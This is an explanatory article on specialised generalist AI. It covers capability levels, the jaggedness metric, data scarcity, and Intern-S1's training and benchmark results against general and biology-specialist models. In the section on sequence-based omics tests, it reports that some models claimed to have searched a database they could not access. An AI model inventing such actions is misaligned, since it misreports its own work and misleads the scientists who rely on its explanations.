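# Specialised generalist AI: scarce domain data, expert-level evaluation and the safety of narrow superhuman ability

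## What a specialised generalist is, and why it is hard to build

A specialised generalist is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that matches or beats human experts in at least one profession or science while staying competent across ordinary tasks. It combines strengths that earlier systems had separately. A Go program can defeat top professionals at the board game but do nothing else. Chatbots built on large language models, which are neural networks that learn by predicting text, can respond on almost any subject, but for years their answers on most subjects were worse than a specialist's.

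Kaiyan Zhang, Biqing Qi and Bowen Zhou, of Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, introduced the specialised generalist in 2024 as a milestone on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. AGI has become hard to define. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company suggested that AGI had arrived or was close. Two weeks later, Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI had arrived years before by some older definitions, but that by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. The specialised generalist is a more modest target and seems easier to check.

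### Breadth and performance

Much of the debate about where a system stands relies on two axes from Google DeepMind. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) separates performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) from generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well). A system can have one without the other, as with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow.

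Performance has five grades above ordinary software. An Emerging system equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled human. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th and an Exceptional system the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone. A percentile means little unless the comparison group is known. The 90th percentile of all adults at reading chest X-rays might be somebody with no medical training, whereas the 90th percentile of people who have the skill is a very good radiologist. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind proposal, would test systems on ten mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning, against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample is a sensible baseline for general ability but a poor one for professional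 skill.

A system is either narrow, meaning it handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, or general, meaning it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A general system is rated by the level it reaches on most tasks, though it may do far better on a few. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, so they rated them "Emerging AGI" overall. They did not settle which tasks to include or what share of them a system must pass, though they expected that share to be very high but probably below 100%.

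In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel proposed five levels of generality instead. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that the DeepMind scheme treats breadth as all or nothing. This is a defect when rating specialised generalists, because a system that is Expert in chemistry and Emerging elsewhere gets the same overall rating as one that is Emerging throughout.

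### The 2024 definition

Zhang, Qi and Zhou (2024), in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, added a column for such a system, "Broad", between narrow and general. Their specialised generalist reaches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults in one domain and keeps general abilities at least comparable to those of an unskilled human. They argued that raising every ability at once is slow, while a single expert-level ability makes a system useful early and brings in feedback that helps it improve. They laid out three stages, followed by Expert AGI.

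| Stage | Specialised ability | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults in one domain | Comparable to, or slightly better than, an unskilled human |
| Competent | Mastery of about 20% of typical tasks and domains | At least the median of skilled adults |
| Expert | 90th percentile on about 90% of tasks | Between the 50th and 90th percentiles of skilled adults |
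| Expert AGI | At least the 90th percentile across a wide range of tasks | The same |

In 2024 they thought that medical language models were approaching the Emerging stage and that nothing had gone further.

The thresholds are less firm than they look in the table. Zhang and colleagues refer in one place to the 90th percentile of skilled adults and in another to surpassing 90% of human experts, which is a harder test if "experts" means the best-trained members of a profession. The 20% figure comes from the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that a fifth of the causes produce four-fifths of the effects, and not from a count of tasks. The Expert stage is also hard to distinguish from Expert AGI on the DeepMind scale, which requires 90th-percentile performance on most tasks, not all. A system that reached that level on nine tasks in ten would arguably already be Expert AGI.

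The 2024 definition's minimum for general ability now excludes few systems. It corresponds to the Emerging level, which the chatbots of 2023 had already reached, and models have since risen well above it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) describes current models as superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough to match the median human on most cognitive tasks. Whether a system built on a recent language model meets the 2024 definition therefore depends on its expertise.

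### Three systems against the definition

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its successor AlphaZero easily meet the requirement for expertise. Morris and colleagues put AlphaGo at the 99th percentile and AlphaZero above all humans. Both lack general ability, since neither can answer a question in words.

AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, fails in the same way. Percentiles are also a poor measure of its ability, because hardly anyone predicts protein structures unaided and the group of "skilled adults" is therefore tiny. Biologists judge AlphaFold against structures measured in laboratories, and for many scientific tasks that kind of external check is more useful than a comparison with humans.

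GPT-6 Astra is a harder case. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects its published scores: 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use), 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The mathematics score makes it hard to deny that Astra is an expert in at least one domain, and it outperforms an unskilled person on most text-based tasks, so it is reasonable to call it an Emerging specialised generalist. Whether it has reached the Competent stage is unclear, because none of these scores is a percentile of skilled adults and there is no agreed list of "typical tasks" from which to take 20%. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can be only partly credited to Astra, because a stronger internal model produced the proof and Astra formalised and verified it.

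Researchers can put a number on such unevenness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, take the model's score *x* on each task, subtract the human average *μ* and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

They cap *z*, for example at 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result does not dominate the rest. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the capped values across tasks. In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, so *z* = 1.99. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, giving *z* = −1.02. Its *J* for the two tasks is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro had *z* values of 2.29 and 0.47 and a *J* of 0.91, so it was both stronger and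 less jagged on these tasks. The example covers only two tasks, and the human groups differ because the contest figures describe people selected for mathematical ability.

A specialised generalist is identified by how high its lowest scores are and by having at least one peak, not by a high *J*. Across ten tasks, a Go program that scores +3 in Go and −3 in everything else has a *J* of 1.8. A system that scores +3 in one task and exactly average in the other nine has a *J* of only 0.9, but only this system fits the definition.

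### The case for specialists

Some researchers think it is a mistake to aim for generality. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that humans are not general. In their view, evolution fitted people to a particular set of tasks, which people mistake for all tasks because they cannot see what they are unable to do. Even Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human chess player, is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer program plays far better. They therefore consider it inconsistent to define AGI using humans as the model, and they criticise *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) for requiring the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

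They also argue that specialists outperform generalists wherever resources are limited. An organism that improves in one niche often gets worse in another. In machine learning, tasks can compete for a network's capacity or pull its parameters in conflicting directions, so training on one can worsen performance on another. This is called negative transfer. AlphaFold made its gains by concentrating on predicting protein structures, and they doubt that a system also built to fold laundry would match it.

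In place of AGI, they propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They argue for measuring how quickly it acquires a new skill, because learning speed is a single quantity, whereas a checklist of abilities would never end.

LeCun had made an earlier version of the argument on a podcast, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered it in December 2025, as The Decoder reported. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree around what it is learning. But he wrote that generality concerns what an architecture can learn in principle, given enough time, memory and data, and that in this sense human brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines, able to learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that time, memory and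 attention are always limited, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Both statements can be true, because Hassabis is talking about what a system could learn with unlimited resources and LeCun's side about what it does learn with limited resources. Neither statement settles whether one model with limited resources can be expert at chemistry and still competent at everything else. Goldfeder and colleagues use mathematics to address that question.

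### What the No Free Lunch theorem supports

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem has the same weight. Related results hold for prediction, and a toy case shows why. A learner sees two yes-or-no answers and must predict a third. The rule "repeat the second answer" succeeds on four of the eight possible sequences, as does every other fixed rule, including "give the opposite of the second answer".

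If we remove the two sequences that alternate throughout, yes-no-yes and no-yes-no, six remain. Predicting that the third answer will repeat the second is right for four of them, and predicting the opposite is right for two, so a small amount of regularity is enough to make one rule twice as good as the other.

Real tasks have a lot of regularity, much of it shared. Medicine, law and plumbing all involve arithmetic, cause and effect, and reading English sentences. The theorem shows that a learner needs assumptions that fit its problems, which Hassabis also accepts, but it doesn't show that the problems people care about differ too much for one learner to fit them all.

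In theory, there can be a best general learner if tasks are not all weighted equally. Genewein and colleagues use a measure of intelligence that averages performance over all computable tasks but gives simpler ones more weight. A specialised algorithm may win on any fixed benchmark, but as the set of tasks widens, an idealised learner known as AIXI is guaranteed to overtake it eventually. AIXI is impossible to compute, so nobody can build it, but it shows that the theorem alone cannot justify the objection to generality.

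The remaining argument, from limited resources, is better. Goldfeder and colleagues observe that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each. This assumes that each task needs its own share, so the argument weakens to the extent that tasks have parts in common, and they concede that joint training can help when tasks do. They also make an exception for a combined system that recovers specialisation internally, for example by routing each query to a different subset of its parameters, as some large language models already do. This exception is large, because a model that sends chemistry questions to one part of itself and travel plans to another could meet the 2024 definition of a specialised generalist. The disagreement is then about how much performance such a model loses to negative transfer in practice, which experiments would have to measure.

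Goldfeder and colleagues also object to language models as such. If a model writes one word-piece at a time and has a chance *e* of getting each one wrong, it will get an answer of *n* pieces entirely right with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At an error rate of 1%, an answer of 100 pieces is entirely right about 37% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one, but a model can recover by rereading its reasoning, or by running its code and fixing it.

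Some evidence on adaptation has appeared since the proposal to measure it, and it favours a general model. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, so the system must work out the goal for itself. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. It scored 62.7% on the standard test setup and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning between requests, so the software around a model also matters. These results show a language model adapting quickly in one family of tasks. Counting actions leaves out the enormous training that came before, which is where the AGI researcher Joscha Bach, whom Musser interviewed, sees the real shortfall. He thinks a truly intelligent system would read far less than people do and learn better from it.

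Measuring learning speed also requires someone to choose tasks, in this case which new skills to time, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful. Their proposal is a good supplement to a measure of present ability, but it does not replace one, because a hospital choosing a diagnostic system still needs to know how well it diagnoses today.

### How a model acquires a skill

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model processes a vast amount of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the piece that actually followed more likely. The usual penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct piece, so the penalty is 0.69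 if *p* was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The correct piece is already in the text, so nobody has to label the data. Pretraining can therefore use text on this scale, which gives the model breadth.

Continued pretraining repeats the pretraining procedure on text from a chosen field, such as chemistry papers. This can change parameters that the model's other abilities depend on, so it may lose some of those abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Fine-tuning comes later and uses far less data. Developers train the model on selected examples, often a request paired with a good response, to change how it behaves.

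Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers. The model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and training shifts the model towards the attempts that scored well. If it succeeds in four of sixteen attempts, the steps that led to those successes become more likely. If all sixteen fail, a simple right-or-wrong score gives it nothing to learn from.

The score can come from a person, another model or an ordinary program. Developers call a score from a program a verifiable reward, such as whether code passes its tests or a final number equals the known answer. Go is a clear example because its rules settle who has won, so AlphaZero could produce all the training games it needed by playing against itself. Much of mathematics and programming comes close. No such program can check a treatment plan or a merger agreement, and the quality of either may take years to show.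 One would expect models to improve faster where a program can mark the work. In their 2026 paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues raise the same possibility as a hypothesis to test, suggesting that fine-tuning and verifiable rewards make a model's abilities more uneven while broader pretraining data makes them more even.

### Four kinds of missing data

Past a certain point, a model needs material from the field itself to become an expert, and "there is not enough data" can mean several different things.

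Some data is scarce because the events it records are rare. A disease that affects two hundred people a year produces two hundred case histories a year, and more spending can't increase that number. Synthetic data, which is training text that a model writes by restating or extending real sources, can present those cases in many forms, but it can't provide observations of new patients.

Confidential data may be plentiful, but developers lack permission to use it. Hospitals hold patient records, law firms hold client files, and chemical companies hold the results of failed experiments, which journals seldom publish. The remedies are legal and institutional: a contract, the removal of names, or training on the owner's premises.

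Experts know a good deal that nobody has ever written down. An experienced negotiator knows which clause the other side will give up, and a bench chemist can tell from the look of a mixture that a reaction is going wrong. Textbooks omit such knowledge because practitioners learn it from one another. More documents will not help, so developers have to ask the experts to record what they know, usually by paying them.

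Finally, data may be plentiful and open but lack reliable labels. An archive of a million scans is of limited use for teaching diagnosis if specialists disagree about what the scans show, or if no one followed the patients long enough to find out who was right. Goldfeder and colleagues note that large, reliably labelled datasets are often missing outside carefully curated benchmarks. Their best example of specialisation, AlphaFold, had a public archive of protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so its success owes something to unusually good labels as well as to its narrow focus.

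A single field can have all of these problems at once, and solving one does little to solve the others. For example, giving a developer access to a hospital's records doesn't make its senior surgeons' judgement explicit or establish which of the old diagnoses were correct.

Specialised generalists are hard to build because domain data is scarce and benchmark scores are hard to relate to the performance of skilled professionals. Safety is a third obstacle, since people may be unable to check a system that surpasses human ability in one field. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 about a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning, though others hope that specialised generalists will be easier to control.

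## Intern-S1: a science model built to be both general and expert

Companies were building language models for single professions before the term "specialised generalist" existed. In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model it had trained on a mix of financial and general text. According to *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023), it did much better than earlier models on financial tasks and at least as well on some general ones. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) ranks it behind two much larger general models, PaLM and BLOOM, but ahead of models of its size. GPT-4, a general model that OpenAI released the same month, soon matched or passed BloombergGPT on many financial tests.

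In medicine, too, a general model overtook a specialised one. Google made Med-PaLM 2 by fine-tuning its general model PaLM for medical questions, and raised its scores further with elaborate prompts that included examples written by experts. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) introduced Medprompt, a prompting method with which GPT-4 beat Med-PaLM 2 by large margins without any medical fine-tuning. GPT-4 scored 90.2% with this method on MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. A follow-up, *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), argues that specialised pretraining was crucial while models were small, but that larger general models now do better without it.

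That argument works best for subjects the public web covers well. GPT-4 had no special medical training, but such a large body of training text includes a great deal of medicine. It includes far fewer crystal structures, reaction conditions or protein sequences. When the Shanghai AI Laboratory compared open models over time, it found that scores on popular tests of mathematics and general knowledge had risen quickly, while scores in chemistry and materials science had hardly moved.

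In response, the laboratory released Intern-S1 in July 2025 and called it a specialised generalist in a technical report the following month. Bowen Zhou, who co-wrote the 2024 definition with two others, contributed to it. *Intern-S1* (2025) explains that the developers started with Qwen3-235B, an open general model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and added one component for images and another for measurements over time, such as seismic waves. The resulting model has 241 billion parameters. It uses a "mixture of experts" design, in which a router selects a few of the network's many sub-networks for each token (a word or piece of a word), so only 28 billion parameters are active at once.

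### Finding the science on the web

Web pages about the six sciences the developers wanted (mathematics, physics, chemistry, life science, earth science and materials science) are numerous but make up only about 2% of the text that crawlers collect. Because it would cost too much to have a strong language model judge every page, the developers had it label a sample, then trained small classifiers to imitate its labels and ran those on every page. To check that the labelling instructions were not fitted to one kind of source, they also tried them on text from other sources, such as PDF documents when the target was web pages. They filtered life science strictly and materials science loosely because the web has far more pages about life science.

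Human reviewers found that the share of relevant text had risen from about 2% to over 50%. This measures how clean the selected text is, but not how many good pages the classifiers threw away. Those losses matter more in a field that had few good pages to begin with.

A second process dealt with whole websites. Pages from one site tend to share the same faults, such as a navigation bar that ends up in the middle of the text. A language model examined a few hundred pages from each site, and the developers used the results to decide whether to keep the site, discard it or have a model rewrite it.

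PDF documents hold much of the scientific knowledge that web pages leave out, but software often garbles their equations. Models that read a page as an image do better, though they take about twenty times as long. The developers ran a fast parser over every page, counted the equations and symbols, and used the counts to choose which pages to send to the slower image-based parser. They sent 5% of pages from archived libraries and 3% of pages from the web. If the fast parser takes one unit of time per page, archive pages take an average of 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units each, a tenth of the time the slow parser alone would take. Removing garbled and duplicated text then cut about 20% of the tokens from the archives, and a stricter filter kept half of the material from web PDFs.

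The developers continued Qwen3's pretraining on 5 trillion tokens, over 2.5 trillion of which came from these methods. The rest was general text, commonly included to guard against catastrophic forgetting. All of the material had already been published, so these methods can recover diluted and badly formatted knowledge, but they cannot recover the failed experiments that companies keep private or the skills that chemists never write down.

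### A separate tokeniser for molecules

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, and the model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. Ordinary tokenisers work well on ordinary prose, but chemists often write molecules in a notation called SMILES, in which C1CCCC1 stands for a ring of five carbon atoms. A tokeniser built from text with few such strings splits them into many small fragments.

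Shared embeddings cause a subtler problem. The letter C means carbon in a molecule, cytosine in a DNA sequence and the third option in a multiple-choice question. If all three share an embedding, the most common use dominates it. Intern-S1's tokeniser first detects which parts of the input are molecules or proteins, using either tags the user adds or rules and chemistry software. It then splits each type of input differently and gives it separate embeddings.

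The developers measured the benefit in characters per token. On SMILES strings, their tokeniser fit up to 70% more characters into each token than the tokenisers of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, so a molecule that takes another model 100 tokens might take Intern-S1 about 59. Using fewer tokens saves computation, but the compression ratio doesn't show whether separate embeddings also make the model better at chemistry.

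### One reward from a thousand tasks

After pretraining and a round of training on selected answers, the developers trained Intern-S1 with reinforcement learning on more than 1,000 kinds of task at once, from logic puzzles and chemical formulas to casual conversation. These tasks produce feedback in incompatible forms, so the developers used a method called Mixture-of-Rewards to convert the feedback into a single number for each answer.

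When the correct answer is known, fixed rules and a small checking model together decide whether the response is right. The model is included because rules alone tend to reject correct answers in an unexpected form. A program can check solutions to generated puzzles. Chat and creative writing have no correct answer, so their score comes from POLAR, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge how close a response is to a reference response.

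Tasks also differ in difficulty and in how quickly a model learns them, so a simple mixture would overtrain some and neglect others. The developers first trained on each domain separately to see how it behaved, then set the proportions. They had a smaller model try each question with a known answer eight times, and dropped those it got right every time or at most twice. During the main training, they also discarded questions that Intern-S1 itself got all right or all wrong in eight attempts, because it could learn nothing from them. They reported state-of-the-art results with a tenth of the reinforcement learning time of recent work.

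Two of these choices may limit how expert the model can become. The developers removed questions that a small model seldom solves because they are often ambiguous or mislabelled, but this probably removed the hardest valid problems too. The reference responses for POLAR came from other leading language models. Training a model to produce similar responses can make it pleasant to talk to, but is unlikely to teach it professional judgement that those models lack. Rewards based on experts' rubrics are one attempt to teach that judgement.

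### Intern-S1-Pro and conflicting data

In March 2026 the laboratory described a successor, Intern-S1-Pro, which has about a trillion parameters and uses 22 billion of them for each token. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) argues that science needs a large model because each field has its own notation and ways of reasoning, much as a translation system needs more parameters to handle more languages.

The developers made the larger model by quadrupling the number of sub-networks in Intern-S1, which can easily damage what a model has learned. They sorted the sub-networks into groups and gave every group copies of those the old router had most often ranked first or second. In a trial on a 30-billion-parameter model, the version expanded this way did slightly better than the original after 2,000 training steps, while a method that spread the top eight sub-networks across the groups lost more than 20 points.

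Goldfeder and colleagues argued for specialist models but made an exception for models that route each query to a specialised part of themselves. Intern-S1-Pro has a router that could do this, but it must pick one sub-network from each of eight groups for every token, to keep all the processors equally busy. Any specialisation by subject, such as chemistry or travel planning, would have to develop within the groups, and the developers do not report whether it did.

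Continued pretraining used 6 trillion tokens, and the main novelty was captions for scientific figures. Models learn to read images from pictures paired with descriptions. Journals contain many pictures, but their captions are usually short and comment on a figure without describing it. A caption might name the experiment but not mention that the red curve peaks before the blue one. The developers extracted figures, formulas and tables from PDFs, removed duplicates, and had a large image-reading model write detailed descriptions of the scientific ones. A small model then filtered out garbled or empty text. This produced about 270 billion tokens of captioned images. The data is synthetic but based on real sources, and its weakness is that any mistake the captioning model makes in reading a graph enters the training data.

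Adding science to a general model risks negative transfer, because databases are terse and rigid while everyday prose is loose and varied. The developers took three measures against the conflict:

- They rewrote structured records, such as entries from the chemical database PubChem, as grammatical sentences, and turned bare lists and matrices into answers with a stated scientific meaning.
- They varied the material. Dozens of different instructions accompanied the same scientific content, and a strong model expanded answers that consisted of a single number or conclusion into full chains of reasoning.
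- They put one fixed prefix in front of scientific data and a different one in front of general data, so that the model could learn to treat them as separate contexts.

The prefix is the most interesting of the three measures because it does not try to make the two kinds of data alike. However, a model that learns chemistry under one prefix might use it less well when a chemical question comes up in ordinary conversation. The developers say that the measures reduced conflict and made training more stable, but they base this on the finished model's scores and give no results from a model trained without the measures.

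### Scores in science and elsewhere

The best evidence that Intern-S1 kept its breadth is that it scored higher than Qwen3-235B, the model it was built from, on both general and scientific tests. The score rose from 82.2 to 83.5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 71.1 to 77.3 on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, and from 85.0 to 86.7 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Scientific scores rose much more, from 28.7 to 51.0 on SmolInstruct (small molecules) and from 52.1 to 75.0 on MatBench (properties of materials). Some of the general gains presumably came from the later reinforcement learning, so it may have repaired some damage done by continued pretraining.

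Intern-S1 still trailed the leading closed models of 2025 on general text. Grok-4, for example, scored 87.5 on GPQA and 92.8 on IFEval. Intern-S1-Pro likewise trails the leading closed models of early 2026 on general text.

| Test | Subject | Intern-S1-Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciReasoner | Reasoning across sciences | 55.5 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Biology-Instructions | DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 52.5 | 10.2 | 12.0 |
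| SmolInstruct | Small molecules | 74.8 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| MatBench | Properties of materials | 72.8 | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| SFE | Expert questions on scientific images | 52.7 | 47.5 | 58.9 |
| MicroVQA | Microscope images | 63.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge and reasoning | 86.6 | 85.9 | 89.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | University questions with images | 72.8 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| IMO-Answer-Bench | Olympiad mathematics | 77.3 | 86.3 | 81.3 |
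| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 74.3 | 87.7 | 86.9 |

In the full results, which also include two open models, Intern-S1-Pro came first on six of nine scientific tests but only two of twelve general ones. It trailed the leaders most in programming, where it scored 13 points below GPT-5.2. OpenAI may simply have had more computing power and better data, so the gap doesn't prove that training on science weakened the model's programming. The developers did not build a version with the same training budget and no extra science, which would have shown how much the specialisation reduced general performance.

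The scientific leads also need careful interpretation, because practice at a particular kind of question seems to explain part of them. They are largest on tests such as Biology-Instructions, which comes with millions of training examples in the same format as the test questions. The developers confirm that they trained on that dataset. On SFE and MicroVQA, where experts wrote or checked around a thousand questions about images, Gemini 3 Pro was ahead by about six points.

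Progress within science was uneven too. Intern-S1-Pro scored 24 points higher than its predecessor on SmolInstruct but 2 points lower on both MatBench and XLRS-Bench, which uses very large satellite images. The MatBench scores are not strictly comparable, because the developers switched off step-by-step reasoning for Intern-S1-Pro.

The 2024 definition requires a comparison with skilled adults, but the developers use these scores to compare their models only with other models, even on ChemBench, which was designed to compare models with chemists. Intern-S1-Pro is clearly a generalist and clearly unusual in science, but the evidence that it is an expert is incomplete.

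### The comparison with a biology specialist

The developers' boldest claim is that a large generalist can beat a specialist at the specialist's own work. They tested this against ChatMultiOmics, which He, Ren and colleagues (2024) built from Llama-3.1-8B, a small general model, in *Biology-Instructions*. The work consists of 21 tasks in which a model reads DNA, RNA or protein sequences and predicts properties such as whether a stretch of DNA switches on a gene or how stable a protein is at high temperature.

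He and colleagues assembled over 3 million training examples. They trained the model first on raw biological sequences, then on questions and answers, and finally on about 8,000 answers with written reasoning. Without the first stage, the model did little better than chance, as did GPT-4o, which had been trained on plenty of textbook biology but not on sequences.

Intern-S1-Pro, the generalist, averaged 52.5 across the 21 tasks, compared with 39.2 for ChatMultiOmics, and scored higher on 17 of them. Two tasks account for nearly half of the difference in averages: predicting how brightly a protein fluoresces (78.1 versus 2.6) and predicting what an enzyme does (72.7 versus 19.8). Without those two, the averages are 50.0 and 42.2. The averages are also only a rough comparison because they combine different measures, and guessing scores about 0 on some and about 50 on others.

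This comparison is better than most because both models learned from the same biological facts, but they still differ in several ways. Intern-S1-Pro has 125 times as many parameters in total, although only about three times as many are active for each token. Its developers also rewrote the shared data in more fluent language. To save computation, He and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters and left most of Llama's own unchanged, so their specialist was a modest one. Testing whether general knowledge helps with biology would require training two models of equal size, one on everything and one on biology alone. The result does show that a lab can beat a small specialist without giving up breadth.

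Familiarity with the test format does complicate the comparison with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 10.2 and 12.0 on the same tasks. Nobody suggests that those models were trained on millions of similar examples, so their low scores reflect a lack of training in reading sequences more than a lack of biological knowledge.

A later retest gave more mixed results. In *Tool-Augmented On-Policy Distillation for LLM Domain Adaptation in Sequence-Based Omics Tasks*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected 1,160 questions on six of the tasks and ran 17 models on them. Several of the researchers work at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so the test is not fully independent. Intern-S1-Pro again beat ChatMultiOmics on four tasks, including finding promoters, where the reading of a gene begins (47.9 against 20.7). It lost narrowly on chemical modifications of RNA and badly on sorting non-protein-coding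 RNA into families, with 17.7% correct against 83.3%. It had also been behind on these two tasks in the original comparison. A general model can evidently fail to learn a skill that a much smaller model learns well, even with the same facts available.

More specialised models did even better on particular tasks. ChatNT, which handles only DNA, scored 86.9 on predicting chemical marks that regulate genes, while Intern-S1-Pro scored 20.6. Ying and colleagues could not rule out overlap between training data and test questions, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss.

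They also tested whether models could justify their predictions. For each question, experts helped to develop a list of relevant evidence, such as a known sequence pattern at a particular position, and the score was the share of these items that a model mentioned. The order of the models reversed on this test, with Grok-4 averaging 21.1%, Gemini 3 Pro 16.2%, GPT-5.2 11.1% and Intern-S1-Pro 2.4%. The older Intern-S1 had scored 8.9%, so its successor was worse at explaining its predictions even though the predictions themselves had improved.

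Ying and colleagues suspect that the science models rely on superficial patterns in the sequences. Another possible explanation is that their training rewarded short answers. Their answers averaged 47 tokens, compared with 857 for the general models, and an answer that short can't mention much evidence, whatever the model has learned. Longer answers aren't necessarily honest either, because some models claimed to have searched a database they had no access to. Neither an unexplained answer nor an invented search gives a biologist much help in deciding whether to spend a month testing a prediction.

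Neither comparison includes GPT-6 Astra or other frontier models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether Intern-S1-Pro still leads in reading sequences.

### Whether specialising still pays

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 48 models in *Survey of Specialized Large Language Model* and concluded that specialists in medicine, finance, law and other fields now "consistently outperform" general ones. Their evidence doesn't support "consistently", because it consists of improvements that developers reported for individual models, mostly on different tests and against different competing models. For example, they count Med-PaLM 2 as a success, although GPT-4 overtook it in the year of its release. The lead researchers also work at Xiaoduo AI, a company with an interest in fine-tuned models for online shopping.

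Comparing models that differ only in their specialised training is more informative. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text. When the models had to pick the right definition of a medical term from five options, the general model got 76.1% right and the medical one 74.1%, with overlapping margins of error. When they had to decide whether a term in a patient's notes was jargon, the general model scored 58.8% and the medical one 53.1%, while guessing would have scored 50%. The medical model was also overconfident on both tasks.

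The second result is weaker than it looks. Of the 368 cases that only UltraMedical got wrong, 367 were terms that it labelled as jargon and the answer key did not. But every term in the test came from an expert-compiled collection of words too hard for patients with limited schooling. Keng and Sun reclassified some as ordinary words because their medical meaning resembled an everyday dictionary definition, so UltraMedical may have been right about a number of them. The result still shows that medical fine-tuning failed to improve one small model's understanding of terms, which is enough to refute "consistently" but not to show that fine-tuning is generally useless.

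Retrieval is an alternative to specialised training. A program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) compared the two approaches on 81 medical meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. The model had to write each meta-analysis's conclusion, either from the title alone or with the abstracts of the original studies. Three other language models scored the conclusions from 0 to 5, and their scores agreed fairly well with those of people with medical or biological training.

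Ha and colleagues compared Gemma 27B, a general model from Google, with MedGemma 27B, its medically trained version. Without sources, Gemma scored 1.77 and MedGemma 2.17. With all the right abstracts, they scored 2.58 and 2.72, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The abstracts therefore raised Gemma's score by 0.81 points, about twice the 0.40-point gain from medical training without sources.

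The design favours retrieval, however, because Ha and colleagues kept only meta-analyses whose conclusions a model could infer from the abstracts. When the program had to find those abstracts among 25,000 others and could return only five per query, MedGemma led by 0.31 points, more than twice its lead with perfect retrieval. Medical knowledge may help more when the search is imperfect, as it usually is in practice.

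Retrieval also makes a model depend on its sources. In another test, Ha and colleagues reversed the factual claims in every abstract, and all the models wrote fluent conclusions from the false evidence, scoring about 1 out of 5. Their task was to summarise what they were given, but a doctor would want a warning if the evidence contradicted everything known about a drug. The medically trained model was no better than the others at giving one.

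Other researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory are trying to avoid the choice between retraining and retrieval. *Nirvana* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that adjusts a few of its internal settings to each input as it reads. The model predicted biomedical, financial and legal text better than comparable designs and matched the best of them on general tests. With 1.3 billion parameters, it is too small to show whether the idea can produce an expert.

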